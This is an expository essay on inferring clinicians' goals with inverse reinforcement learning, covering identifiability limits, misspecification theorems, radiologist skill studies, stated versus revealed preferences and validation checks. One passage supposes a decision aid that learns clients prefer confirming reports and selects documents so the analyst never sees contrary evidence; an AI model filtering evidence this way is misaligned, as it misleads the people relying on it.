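We can learn at most the policy π from records, and we then have to split it into a planner p and a reward function R. But every reward function is compatible with every policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and always return that policy. So even a perfect record of what a doctor would do in every situation does not rule out any goal unless we assume something about her planner.

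Scientists often resolve this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Since every compatible pair reproduces the doctor's policy, no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. The doctor might want nothing at all and act purely from habit. She might be perfectly rational and want only to take the actions she takes. Or she might want to avoid all those actions but always choose the option she wants least.

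A believable account of the doctor is probably longer, because it has to describe her biases and how strong each one is. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of those people's preferences would need to include the size of the effect for each product. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a believable account is likely to be longer, but they do not prove it.

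They do show that simplicity cannot separate a believable account from one that reverses both the goals and the way people choose. In the vasopressor example, the reversed goals would be to keep patients below the target and to use as much of the drug as possible. If doctors with these goals also choose worse options exponentially more often than better ones, they will still treat 73% of one group and 40% of the other. The program that describes them is only slightly longer than the original.

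These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the believable account is very short, but that would build the answer into the language. No designer of a decision aid would take the mirror-image doctor seriously, but only because designers already assume something about doctors. They can't use that assumption to tell whether a real doctor dislikes a drug or underestimates it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that goal inference needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. People presumably share many of these assumptions, since they often agree when they judge each other's mistakes.

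### Reward functions that look alike

Knowing the right choice model removes much of the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and their related papers, work out what remains. Under both Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, there are two ways to change a reward function without changing behaviour.

One is *potential shaping*, which attaches a number Φ to each state and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

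r₂(s, a, s′) = r₁(s, a, s′) + β·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is 10 when the patient's blood pressure is stable and 0 when it is not, and the discount factor β is 0.99. Stabilising the patient then adds 9.9 to the reward, and each further step with stable pressure subtracts 0.1. Over an unlimited future, the discounted subtractions total 9.9, which cancels the bonus. A clinician who looked at the reward function would see a large bonus for stabilising patients, but the bonus would not affect any decision.

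The other change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. If a drug works in half of a group of patients, a reward of 4 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as a reward of 2 for giving the drug, whatever the result. We cannot tell from the doctor's choices for that group whether she values the result or the act of treating. The vasopressor calculation avoided this problem because it was based on the assumption that success was worth the same in both groups.

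Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by these two changes and a positive scale factor. IRL can therefore recover a doctor's ranking of every possible treatment policy in the setting where she works, given enough data and the right model of her noisy choices.

We can infer less about a doctor's goals if she always chooses optimally, because we see only her favourite option. If she always gives noradrenaline, we cannot tell which drug she would want in a shortage.

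The remaining ambiguity becomes a problem when treatment effects change. Suppose a new version of the drug works in 80% of patients. A doctor who values success at 4 now gets an average reward of 3.2 from giving it, while one who values the act of treating still gets 2. Skalse and Abate show that none of the three standard models can guarantee the correct optimal policy once treatment effects or the discount factor change. This weakens the main argument for inferring goals instead of copying behaviour, which is that goals should carry over to new treatments. A change in the mix of patients doesn't cause this problem if the treatments affect each kind of patient as before.

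### Which errors each choice model tolerates

No choice model describes doctors exactly, so it matters how wrong one can be before the inferred goal is wrong too. Skalse and Abate's 2023 results depend on whether we need only the best policy or the full ranking:

| Choice model | Errors it tolerates if we need the best policy | Errors it tolerates if we need the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
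| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if people try every action and choose the best one most often | A wrong temperature |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

Boltzmann rationality is the least strict assumption, but it still requires the best action to be the most common one in every state. Doctors who habitually start a drug too late violate this, because just before they start, they most often wait when they should be treating.

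The 2023 paper counted a reward function as wrong unless it gave exactly the same best policies, or the same ranking of policies, as the true one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures errors on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two reward functions rank policies the same way. It proves that a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to very wrong results, although Skalse and Abate had expected a year earlier that the results would be only slightly wrong. However small the error in the discount factor, they cannot rule out an error of 0.5 in the reward, at which point the two reward functions have almost nothing in common.

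For example, a researcher who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 can add the stable-pressure bonus to any reward function without changing the fit. But if the doctor's discount factor is actually 0.98, the later penalties add up to only 4.9 and no longer cancel the bonus, so stabilising a patient seems worth 5 units more than it is. Since Φ can be any size, positive or negative, this error can be larger than the real reward.

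The same theorem holds for errors about what treatments do, of which the vasopressor problem is one example. The theorem applies to all three standard models and to nearly any sensible alternative.

A small error in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a doctor chooses drug A over drug B 50.1% of the time, but only 49.9% of the time in a limited sample of her decisions. We would then infer that she prefers drug B. Acting on this mistake does little harm if she is almost indifferent, but it could matter if her choices are close to even because she is exhausted and inconsistent.

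These theorems all concern the worst case, showing that badly wrong answers can fit the data but not how often an algorithm would return one. In the vasopressor example, which has only two weights, a small mistake changes the answer only slightly. If the doctors underestimated the drug's effect by 10%, a dose would be worth a gain of 0.26 to them instead of 0.29.

### What each way out assumes

Limiting the reward function to a few weights is therefore one way to reduce the danger. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the candidate reward functions to exclude pairs that are easily confused, but warn that the true one must be among those left.

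Another approach is to build known biases into the choice model. Most IRL methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk. Skalse and Abate describe earlier models by Evans and colleagues for people whose discount rate falls with delay, and by Singh and colleagues for people who are sensitive to risk. Chan, Critch and Dragan tested many such models from psychology and found that a wrong choice model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrink as the model improves. This result is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems, but it helps only if researchers know which biases people have.

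Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn the choice model from data, in a separate step from the reward, and ran into serious practical difficulties. A hospital could try something similar by giving doctors goals in a simulator and recording how they fall short, but it would have to assume that they make the same mistakes with real patients.

Cao and colleagues showed that observing people in several environments can also reduce the ambiguity under maximum causal entropy, provided that people's goals stay the same. More environments do not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce any behaviour in any number of environments.

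Outcomes may also help researchers separate doctors' skill from their preferences, if the researchers can find out which decisions were mistakes and if different doctors see similar patients.

### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) did this for radiologists looking for pneumonia on chest X-rays. They used 4.66 million X-rays from 1999 to 2015, read by 3,199 radiologists at 104 sites. The X-rays came from emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, which treats US military veterans.

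An X-ray usually went to whichever radiologist was on call, so at a given site and time, chance largely determined who read it. The researchers checked this using 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders, such as age, earlier illnesses and vital signs. These strongly predicted whether a patient would receive a pneumonia diagnosis, but hardly predicted whether the patient's radiologist diagnosed it often.

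The researchers counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and then received one within ten days. They could not count false alarms, because once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether she had pneumonia. The 10th and 90th percentiles of radiologists' diagnosis rates were 8.9% and 12.3%. For miss rates, they were 0.2% and 1.8%.

Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. Their miss rate was about 0.29 percentage points higher for each additional percentage point in their diagnosis rate. If radiologists differed only in how much they feared missing a case, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer. Assuming equal skill would imply that diagnosing pneumonia, and so treating it, makes patients more likely to come back with it.

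Radiologists with high diagnosis rates saw patients with a somewhat higher predicted risk of a miss, so slightly sicker patients might explain part of this pattern. At 44 sites where patients' ages were evenly spread across radiologists, this difference almost disappeared, but the slope was even steeper, at 0.34.

To estimate how much skill matters, the researchers fitted a model in which each patient has a level of severity and has pneumonia if that level exceeds a cut-off. The radiologist sees a noisy signal of the severity. Skill is the correlation between the signal and the true severity, which averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. Preference is how many times worse the radiologist considers a miss than a false alarm, which averaged 6.71 and ranged from 5.60 to 7.91.

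If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, the best rule is to diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability is above

1 / (1 + k)

The average radiologist diagnoses pneumonia when its probability is above about 13%. A less skilled radiologist with the same threshold should diagnose more patients, as an invented example shows. Two radiologists each see 100 patients, five of whom have pneumonia. The skilled one picks out five suspicious X-rays, four of which are real cases. The other picks out 20, three of which are real cases. Pneumonia is 80% likely in the first set and 15% likely in the second, so both radiologists diagnose all their suspicious patients. The skilled one makes five diagnoses and misses one case, while the less skilled one makes 20 and misses two. They have the same goals, but someone who assumed equal skill would infer that the less skilled radiologist is far more afraid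 of missing a case.

A rule that allowed her only five diagnoses would do harm. She would have to choose five of the 20 at random, and would miss 4.25 cases on average. If we count each miss as 6.71 false alarms, her errors would rise from the equivalent of 30.4 false alarms to 32.8. Chan and colleagues likewise found in their fitted model that imposing one threshold on every radiologist would make outcomes worse overall. Combining the judgements of two radiologists would close up to 35% of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis.

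The researchers then simulated what would happen if all radiologists had the same skill. Variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39% and variation in miss rates by 78%. When they gave everyone the same preferences instead, variation in diagnosis rates fell by 29% and variation in miss rates hardly changed. These percentages depend on the assumption that severity and signals follow bell-shaped distributions. The evidence that skill differs is stronger, because it depends only on the positive slope and the near-random assignment.

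The count of missed cases can be wrong because a patient may go to a hospital outside the system or develop pneumonia after the first visit. The model allows for late cases, and the results held when the researchers looked only at patients who relied heavily on the system's hospitals. "Skill" also covers more than talent. It may include effort, since the more accurate radiologists spent longer on their reports, and how clearly radiologists communicate with the doctor who ordered the X-ray.

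Chan and colleagues' data can separate radiologists' skill from their preferences, but not their preferences from their beliefs about their own skill. A radiologist who underestimates her accuracy will diagnose more patients to be safe, just like one who worries more about missing a case. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of preference includes such mistaken beliefs.

Skill at carrying out a treatment can also look like a preference for it. In *Diagnosing Expertise*, Currie and MacLeod (2017) found that doctors with better procedural skill used intensive procedures more often across all their patients, while doctors with better decision-making performed fewer caesarean sections in low-risk births and more in high-risk ones. To separate these effects, Currie and MacLeod assumed that doctors have the same preferences.

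The approach would be harder to apply to vasopressors. Shift schedules might assign patients to consultants almost at random, but no later visit shows whether a patient needed a higher blood pressure.

### Fixing the goal and inferring the rest

When outcomes cannot settle the question, a researcher can choose which factors to hold fixed. In *inverse decision modelling*, Jarrett and colleagues divide the factors behind a decision into those the researcher sets and those the algorithm infers. In ordinary IRL, the researcher sets the beliefs and the way of choosing, and the algorithm infers the reward. A hospital that already knows what its care should achieve could instead set the reward and examine how its doctors' behaviour departs from that ideal.

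The researchers' main example infers three characteristics. *Flexibility* measures how far a doctor departs from usual practice when a patient's condition calls for it. If z is the doctor's belief about the patient and π₀ is usual practice, such as a guideline, the probability of action a is

π(a | z) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(f · Q(z, a))

where Q is the value of the action and f is flexibility. Suppose doctors usually treat 20% of patients, and treating this patient is worth one unit more than waiting. A doctor with zero flexibility treats such patients 20% of the time, one with a flexibility of 1 treats them 40% of the time, and one with a flexibility of 3 does so 83% of the time. All three have the same goal.

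*Optimism* measures how far a doctor's beliefs about a treatment lean towards good outcomes. Suppose the evidence is evenly split on whether a vasopressor raises a patient's chance of reaching the target by 0.5 or by 0.2. A neutral doctor expects a gain of 0.35. With the original vasopressor weights, a doctor with an optimism of 1 gives the 0.5 figure a probability of 80% and expects a gain of 0.44. A doctor with an optimism of −1 gives it 20% and expects 0.26. A dose becomes worthwhile at an expected gain of 0.29, so the pessimist leans against a treatment that the other two favour.

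*Adaptivity* measures how readily the doctor's beliefs change as new information arrives. A doctor with low adaptivity might stick to her first impression of a patient even after several test results have contradicted it.

These measures describe behaviour in terms that a clinician can recognise and dispute. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that the impossibility result still applies, and they present the inferred characteristics as an "as-if" interpretation rather than a claim about what a clinician actually thinks. In the vasopressor example, the doctors will look pessimistic if a hospital sets the weight on reaching the target at 9.33, but well informed if it sets the weight at 4.67. An aid that told a doctor she was too pessimistic could therefore be reflecting a difference between her goals and the hospital's.

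### How far ahead people look

Standard IRL also assumes that people consider the whole future. Few doctors can do that over a long illness, and those who look less far ahead can appear to have different goals. In the earlier example, poor responders can have a single dose, which would work better if given in an hour. A doctor who thinks only about the present hour treats 40% of these patients immediately. An algorithm that uses the soft Bellman equations and assumes she considered waiting can explain that figure only by inferring that she likes giving the drug for its own sake and that her weight on reaching the target is below about 1.35, when it is really 4.67.

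Some earlier methods allow for limited foresight but give each person a single planning depth. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the depth vary with the situation. They cite experiments in which people planned less far ahead under time pressure, or stopped considering a course of action once it involved a large loss.

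Their method, SC-AIRL, extends adversarial IRL. It learns one reward function and several policies, each with its own planning depth h. A policy with a depth of five counts the rewards of the next five steps directly and relies on a learned estimate for everything after that. A separate network, the router, then estimates how likely each depth is in each state. The predicted behaviour is a mixture:

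π(a | s) = Σₕ p(h | s) · πₕ(a | s)

If the router gives a probability of 0.7 to a short-sighted policy that would brake with probability 0.9, and 0.3 to a far-sighted policy that would brake with probability 0.4, the predicted probability of braking is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 52 people who guided a simulated pedestrian across a road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. In episodes held out from training, it predicted 64.7% of actions in the pedestrian task, compared with 54.9% for standard adversarial IRL. In the highway task it predicted 71.8%, compared with 62.9%. Measures based on the inferred depth also correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and impulsivity, which suggests that they reflect personal traits or states.

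This is better evidence about behaviour than about goals. SC-AIRL learned a reward function consistent with the standard method's, so the improvement came mostly from modelling how people act on their goals. A mixture of several policies is also more flexible than a single policy, so it might predict better even if the policies differed in something other than planning depth.

SC-AIRL avoids the impossibility result by assuming that a person's reward function stays the same while her foresight changes. This assumption is plausible for someone crossing a simulated road for points. In intensive care, however, a consultant whose patient suddenly deteriorates may stop thinking about tomorrow's kidney function because she has no time to, or because her goal is now to keep the patient alive for the next hour. SC-AIRL would treat both cases as a change in foresight.

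## Comparing what people say they want with what they do

If a consultant stops planning for the next day when a patient deteriorates, she could probably tell us whether her goal has changed or she has run out of time to think. But people don't always act as they say they would. When they don't, a decision aid needs some way to choose between the goals they state and the goals their behaviour suggests, or to combine them.

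### What people say, do and would endorse

Suppose one of the Edinburgh consultants says she favours higher targets for patients with chronic high blood pressure, but her choices imply that she gives little weight to a patient's medical history. If she reviewed her recent cases, she might decide that she should have raised the target more often. Or she might decide that the standard target of 65 was right and that she had overstated her view in the interview. An aid should ideally serve this considered view, but it is harder to observe than what she says or what she does.

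*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) makes a similar distinction in economics, between revealed preferences and *normative preferences*, which represent a person's actual interests. It lists five factors that can separate the two: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and having to weigh the present against the future. A doctor chooses on behalf of someone else, so her considered goals need not concern her own interests, but the same factors can separate those goals from her behaviour. For example, leaving a target at 65 because that is the system's default is a passive choice.

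They also suggest ways to learn about normative preferences, such as asking people, informing them before they choose, or making them decide actively. A hospital could make the consultant decide actively by leaving the target blank, so that she has to enter a number for each patient. If she then enters 72 for patients with chronic high blood pressure, her earlier targets of 65 probably reflected the default more than her priorities.

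### Asking people to make trade-offs

Interviewing a doctor can show that she cares about both the kidneys and the heart, but seldom how much harm to one she would accept to protect the other. *Patient preferences for drug therapy in inflammatory arthritis* groups the methods for measuring stated preferences into four categories. In the first three, people rate the strength of a preference on a scale, rank options, or adjust one option until it seems as good as another, for example by saying what risk of immediate death they would accept for a chance of full health. The fourth includes the *discrete choice experiment*, in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways. Hong, Kesselheim and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Antibiotic Prescribing Preferences in Community Acquired Pneumonia*, used one to study how doctors weigh an antibiotic's efficacy, dosing, side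 effects and risk of resistance.

Gong, Hay and colleagues (2016), in *Prescriber preferences for behavioural economics interventions to improve treatment*, put up to ten such choices to each of 234 primary care providers in Boston and Los Angeles. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for coughs and colds that the drugs cannot help. The researchers asked which of two packages of measures would do most to reduce the provider's own prescribing. A question might look like this:

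| Measure | Package A | Package B |
|---|---|---|
| The computer lists other treatments when the doctor enters the diagnosis | Yes | No |
| The doctor must justify an antibiotic in the patient's record | No | No |
| An email compares the doctor with the colleagues who prescribe least | No | Yes |
| Monthly bonus for low prescribing | None | $100 |
| Extra time per visit | None | None |

Each measure has a weight, and a package's value U is the sum of the weights of what it contains. The probability of choosing package A is then

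P(A) = exp(U_A) / (exp(U_A) + exp(U_B))

This is Boltzmann rationality for a single decision, the same model as in the vasopressor example. Gong and colleagues estimated average weights of 0.746 for the list of treatments, 0.369 for the comparison with colleagues and 0.007 for each dollar of bonus. Package A is worth 0.746 and package B is worth 1.069 (0.369 + 100 × 0.007), so a provider with average weights would choose A 42% of the time. The list is worth as much to that provider as a bonus of about $107 a month (0.746 / 0.007). The researchers used a *mixed logit* model, which also lets the weights vary from person to person.

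Because the researcher writes the options, a questionnaire can include a drug that nobody sells yet. Recorded choices cover only options that people could get, as *Stated patient preferences for overnight at-home diagnostic assessment of sleep disorders* points out. But respondents to a questionnaire don't have to live with the option they tick, so their hypothetical choices can differ from their actual ones. *Heterogeneity in preferences for outcomes of integrated care* calls this difference *hypothetical bias*.

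### What would make doctors prescribe less

The providers in Gong and colleagues' study had just taken part in an 18-month randomised trial of three of these measures, so the researchers could compare the providers' answers with what had worked in the trial.

| Measure | Average weight in the questionnaire | Effect on inappropriate prescribing in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| List of other treatments | 0.75 | No significant reduction |
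| Comparison with colleagues | 0.37 | Significant reduction |
| Written justification | 0.09 (not significantly different from zero) | Significant reduction |

The measure that providers preferred was the only one of the three that did not work. Only 157 providers answered all ten questions, but the results were similar among everyone who answered at least six. Gong and colleagues conclude that stated preferences do not match behaviour, and that a health service relying on the questionnaire could have adopted the least effective measure.

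The study is much weaker evidence about what doctors want for their patients. The doctors were predicting their own behaviour, and a doctor who sincerely wants to prescribe fewer antibiotics can be wrong about what would help her do it. Gong and colleagues suggest that some may also have picked the least inconvenient measure. The trial did not show which measures the doctors preferred either, because the researchers assigned the measures. To compare treatment goals, researchers would have to ask the same doctors about hypothetical patients and check the answers against their real prescriptions.

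The trial suggests that prescribing records can be a misleading guide to doctors' goals. Having to write a justification probably didn't change doctors' views of what is best for a patient with a cough, but it changed what they prescribed. A reward function fitted to their earlier records would make them seem keener on antibiotics than one fitted to records from the trial. Part of that apparent preference would reflect the convenience of prescribing without having to explain themselves.

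Experience may also have changed what the doctors said. Doctors who had used the justification prompt gave it a weight of 0.37, while the control group gave it −0.08, indistinguishable from zero. Doctors who had received the comparison emails did not come to like them more.

### How well stated preferences predict real choices

A study of how doctors choose drugs for alcoholism is closer to what a decision aid needs. Mark and Swait (2003), in *Using stated preference and revealed preference modeling to evaluate prescribing decisions*, related doctors' perceptions of the existing drugs to how often the doctors prescribed them. They also asked doctors to choose between hypothetical drugs that differed in efficacy, side effects, price and other attributes. The weights on these attributes inferred from prescribing and from the hypothetical choices appeared to be equal up to scale, which means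 the doctors made the same trade-offs in both settings but could have been more consistent in one.

Because the researchers used the doctors' own perceptions of the drugs, they did not have to assume that doctors know how well each drug works. But a doctor who often prescribes a drug may rate it more highly because she is used to it, which would make her behaviour and her stated views look more consistent than they are.

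There is more evidence on patients. *Can healthcare choice be predicted using stated preference data?* (de Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues, 2020) compared the stated choices of 377 people with whether they later had a flu vaccination. The model correctly predicted 91% of individual decisions once it allowed people to differ in their preferences and in how consistently they chose. The stated choices of 49 people did not match what they did. Interviews with people in this group pointed to attitudes, support from others, planning and practical barriers, several of which have little to do with the vaccine itself.

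High match rates can mislead when most people make the same choice. In *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences*, Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues (2015) used a discrete choice experiment to predict whether 247 Dutch parents would accept a hepatitis B vaccine for their newborn, and were right 80% of the time. But 84% of the parents accepted it, so predicting that all of them would accept would have been right more often. The model predicted that 23 parents would refuse, but 17 of them had their child vaccinated. Unusual choices matter most for a decision aid, because a fixed rule can handle the common ones.

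A recorded choice sometimes reflects someone else's advice more than the person's own preferences. In hypothetical choices between hospitals, breast cancer patients near Eindhoven who had surgery in 2010 gave clinical results the most weight and travel distance the least. Their answers implied that 58.5% would choose the hospital with the best quality of care, but only 21.7% had gone there, and most had gone to one nearby. Dutch patients usually follow their GP's advice about where to go, and GPs tend to know the specialists at local hospitals. Someone who inferred the patients' goals from where they went would conclude that they cared mainly about distance.

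IRL can estimate the preferences people reveal through their behaviour, which can then be compared with the ones they state. *Eliciting patient preferences and predicting behaviour using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Snoswell and Ye, 2024) applied maximum-entropy IRL to attendance records covering 1,026 courses of care at an immunology clinic in Brisbane. On a scale from −1 to 1, having a video appointment booked scored −0.71 and having an in-person one booked scored −0.76, which suggests a slight preference for video. Both scores are negative because patients would rather finish their treatment and leave. A separate discrete choice experiment with similar patients had also found a general preference for video.

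This agreement only weakly supports either method. The clinic chose the type of appointment, and patients decided only whether to attend. The reward is for having an appointment booked, whether or not the patient attends, and the same model predicts that patients are about 2% more likely to miss a video appointment. The strongest preference for video came from a group of eight patients.

### What to check when the two disagree

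Researchers can test possible explanations for a mismatch by changing one thing at a time. For example, health providers often know that they should give oral rehydration salts for child diarrhoea but don't, even though the salts are cheap and could prevent most of the nearly 500,000 child deaths from diarrhoea each year. In *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?*, Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (2024) tested three explanations in India. When patients said they wanted the salts, prescribing rose by 27 percentage points. Keeping the salts in stock raised provision by 7 percentage points. Removing providers' financial incentives made no difference on average, though it increased prescribing at pharmacies.

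From these results, Wagner and colleagues estimate that 42% of the underprescribing came from providers' belief that patients did not want the salts, 6% from stock-outs and 5% from financial incentives. Applying IRL to the prescriptions alone would probably have suggested that providers cared little about rehydration.

Few hospitals can run experiments like these for every mismatch, but they can work through the likely explanations in order:

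1. Make sure that both sources describe the same people making the same decision, and compare ratios between weights instead of raw weights.
2. Look for constraints. The consultant may want a higher target but have too few nurses to monitor the extra noradrenaline.
3. Look for missing options on both sides. The drug she prefers may have been out of stock, or the questionnaire may have forced a choice between two treatments when she would have given neither.
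4. Look for habits and defaults. If she changes a target only when something goes wrong, have her choose one actively for a few weeks.
5. Find out whether the hospital or the doctor earns more from one of the treatments, and compare her choices with those of similar doctors under a different payment scheme.
6. Consider whether she gave the answer she thought she ought to give. An anonymous questionnaire can help, especially if the researcher assigns anonymity at random and compares the answers.
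7. If a gap remains, show her both her answers and her recent decisions, and ask which she stands by.

*Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection* (Howard, Green and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision aid that weighs antibiotics according to rankings by 49 UK prescribers. The researchers tested it on the records of 336 emergency patients in Boston. The aid chose an effective drug from the World Health Organization's "Access" category, which contains antibiotics less likely to promote resistance, for 75.6% of the patients. The doctors who had treated them did so for 11.9%. The rankings and the prescriptions came from different doctors in different countries, so this difference may not reflect a gap between what doctors say they want and what they do. The UK prescribers also ranked fictional drugs that differed in toxicity and other attributes but not in how likely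 they were to work. The researchers chose how much weight to give to the chance of failure, which may be what the Boston doctors worried about most.

The habit of continuing a treatment is easy to overlook because it takes no effort. According to *Why do hospital prescribers continue antibiotics when it is safe to stop?*, doctors in England stop fewer than 10% of hospital antibiotic prescriptions at the scheduled review, although they could safely stop 20% to 30%. They might be cautious, or they might reconsider a prescription only when something prompts them to.

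In the final step, a doctor who sees her own record may invent a justification for it. Her answer is more convincing if she also changes her behaviour or gives the same answer a month later. Even if a mismatch between what she says and does survives every check, it may not be about her goals, because she may lack the skill to do what she intends or be wrong about the treatment.

### Combining the two sources

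If the two sources agree up to scale, a researcher can fit one set of weights to both. This is *joint estimation*, and it maximises

L(θ, λ) = Σ ln P(recorded decision | θ) + Σ ln P(questionnaire answer | λ·θ)

where θ stands for the weights and λ for how consistent the questionnaire answers are relative to real decisions.

In the vasopressor example, the weights inferred from the records are 4.67 on reaching the target and 1.34 on avoiding a dose. Suppose the doctors also answer questions about a hypothetical vasopressor that is safe to give through an ordinary drip in the arm, whereas the present drug needs a line into a large vein. The weights inferred from their answers are 9.34 on reaching the target, 2.68 on avoiding a dose and 1.2 on avoiding the line. The first two are double the weights from the records, so λ is 2. Dividing 1.2 by λ gives a weight of 0.6 on avoiding the line, on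 the scale of real decisions.

For patients whose chance of reaching the target rises by 0.2, the new drug is then worth 0.2 × 4.67 − 1.34 + 0.6, or about 0.19. The model predicts that doctors would treat 55% of these patients with it, compared with 40% for the present drug. Adding 1.2 instead of 0.6, without accounting for the scale, would give a prediction of 69%.

Ward data could not have provided the weight on avoiding the line, because every patient who received the drug needed a line. Mark and Swait recommend stated preferences for this situation, and also for attributes that are unrecorded or nearly always occur together. In intensive care, for instance, low blood pressure and high lactate often occur together, but a questionnaire can describe a patient with only one of them. *Using discrete choice experiments to measure preferences* (van den Broek-Altenburg and Atherly, 2020) likewise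 recommends discrete choice experiments for questions that insurance claims and health records can't answer.

Before relying on the combined weights, the researcher should fit each source separately. If the separate weights fit much better than the shared ones, the doctors are making different trade-offs in the two settings, and an average would describe neither setting. If doctors accept a dose for a smaller gain in the questionnaire, which tells them how well the drug works, than they do on the ward, they may be underestimating the drug's effect on the ward. With a small questionnaire, finding no difference is weak evidence that the trade-offs are the same.

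### Whose goals should count

An aid that represents a doctor's goals perfectly could still serve the wrong person, because the doctor, the patient and the health service could each want something different from the same prescription. In *Primary care practitioners' experiences managing urinary tract infections*, a British GP describes having to balance the community's interest in preventing antibiotic resistance against "the request from the patient sitting in front of you".

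The clinician has a strong claim to have the aid serve her goals, because she is responsible for the decision and has examined the patient. She will also tend to reject advice that serves goals she doesn't share. But clinicians disagree with each other. Howard and colleagues' aid gave gentamicin the highest typical value when it used rankings from intensive-care doctors or surgeons, and nitrofurantoin when it used those from any other specialty. These differences may suit the patients each specialty sees. If so, an aid's weights should be revised before another department uses it. A clinician can also have goals that give the patient no reason to take a drug, such as avoiding a complaint or finishing the clinic on time.

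Patients have to live with the result, and only they can say how much discomfort they would accept for a longer life. The Indian experiments suggest that letting clinicians guess patients' preferences is risky, since much of the underprescribing came from what providers thought patients wanted. However, a patient in septic shock usually can't answer questions, and one who asks for antibiotics for a cold may be mistaken about what the drugs do.

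A hospital or health service has to consider people other than the current patient, such as the next patient who needs the bed or someone who later catches a resistant infection. Individual doctors may neglect these people. Some primary care clinicians in the review thought resistance was mainly a problem for other countries, or that primary care did not contribute to it. But institutions also want to save money, and patients would have good reason to distrust an aid that pursued savings without telling them.

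One proposal is to mix the different views with an explicit weight. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, combine a score based on the community's view of a case with one based on physicians' view:

combined score = α · community score + (1 − α) · physician score

If the community scores a treatment at 0.8 and physicians score it at 0.3, the combined score is 0.55 when α, the community's weight, is 0.5, and 0.40 when α is 0.2. An aid that recommends anything above 0.5 would recommend the treatment only in the first case. Making α visible lets people debate the weighting, which they can't do when it is hidden in past prescriptions. But the software learns α from data, and in simulations it gave the community less weight as the community's feedback became noisier. A community that struggles to give clear feedback would lose influence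 for a reason unrelated to how much its goals matter.

It seems better to assign the weight according to who bears the consequences. If a choice affects only the patient, such as one between time in hospital and comfort at home, her goals should decide. If it puts others at risk, the institution can set limits, as long as the doctor and patient can see them. The clinician's own priorities matter most where the patient and institution leave the choice to the clinician's judgement. IRL cannot divide the weight this way, because a doctor's behaviour mixes all three sets of goals. For example, a GP who gives in to patients' requests for antibiotics will appear to value the drugs for their own sake.

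Intelligence analysts work on questions that other people have commissioned, so their agency has a good claim to decide what an aid should help them find out, but a weaker claim to decide which evidence they see. If an aid learned that the agency's customers prefer reports that confirm their expectations, and selected documents to match, the analyst might never find a document that proves the customers wrong.

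## Checking an inferred goal before relying on it

Designers of a decision aid need evidence that they have correctly inferred the goals it is meant to serve. Nobody can look up a consultant's true reward function, so the evidence has to be indirect. It makes sense to start with checks that need only a computer, and to ask for clinicians' time if the inferred reward function passes.

### Recovering a known goal

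A researcher can write a reward function, simulate doctors who follow it, and run the whole analysis on the simulated records. In the vasopressor example, the simulated doctors would have weights of 4.67 on reaching the target and 1.34 on avoiding a dose. The analysis should show that a dose is worth giving for a gain of about 0.29. The simulated records need the same number of patients, time steps and gaps as the real ones, or the test will be too easy.

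*Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) grades the results of such tests by whether the recovered reward function ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, matches it only on the best policies, or does neither. A decision aid usually needs the full ranking, because it has to identify what a doctor would want when her first choice is unavailable.

Matching the simulated doctors' behaviour is not enough to show that an inferred goal is reliable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019) tested Abbeel and Ng's method on a 16-by-16 grid with a known reward, and the method returned unreliable weights.

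If an algorithm fails this test, it is unlikely to do better with real doctors. Passing is weaker evidence, because the simulated doctors follow the choice model that the algorithm assumes. The researcher should therefore also simulate doctors who violate that model. For example, if the simulated doctors believe the drug is half as effective as it is, the algorithm will infer a weight of about 2.33 on reaching the target, half the true weight, and still fit their choices perfectly. This shows the researcher how much the mistake would distort the inferred weight, but not whether real doctors make it.

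### Predicting decisions the algorithm has not seen

The next check is to fit the reward function to real records from some patients and use it to predict how others were treated. The researcher should hold out whole patients, or preferably whole wards, because consecutive hours of one patient's stay are very similar.

Predictions based on an inferred goal should be at least as good as those of a model that imitates doctors. *Insulin4RL* (2026) provides such a baseline for insulin in intensive care. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its imitation model scored 0.82 for leaving the infusion alone, 0.90 for increasing it, 0.91 for decreasing it and 0.94 for stopping it. A reward function that scored 0.85 on all four would be worse than the imitation model on three of them.

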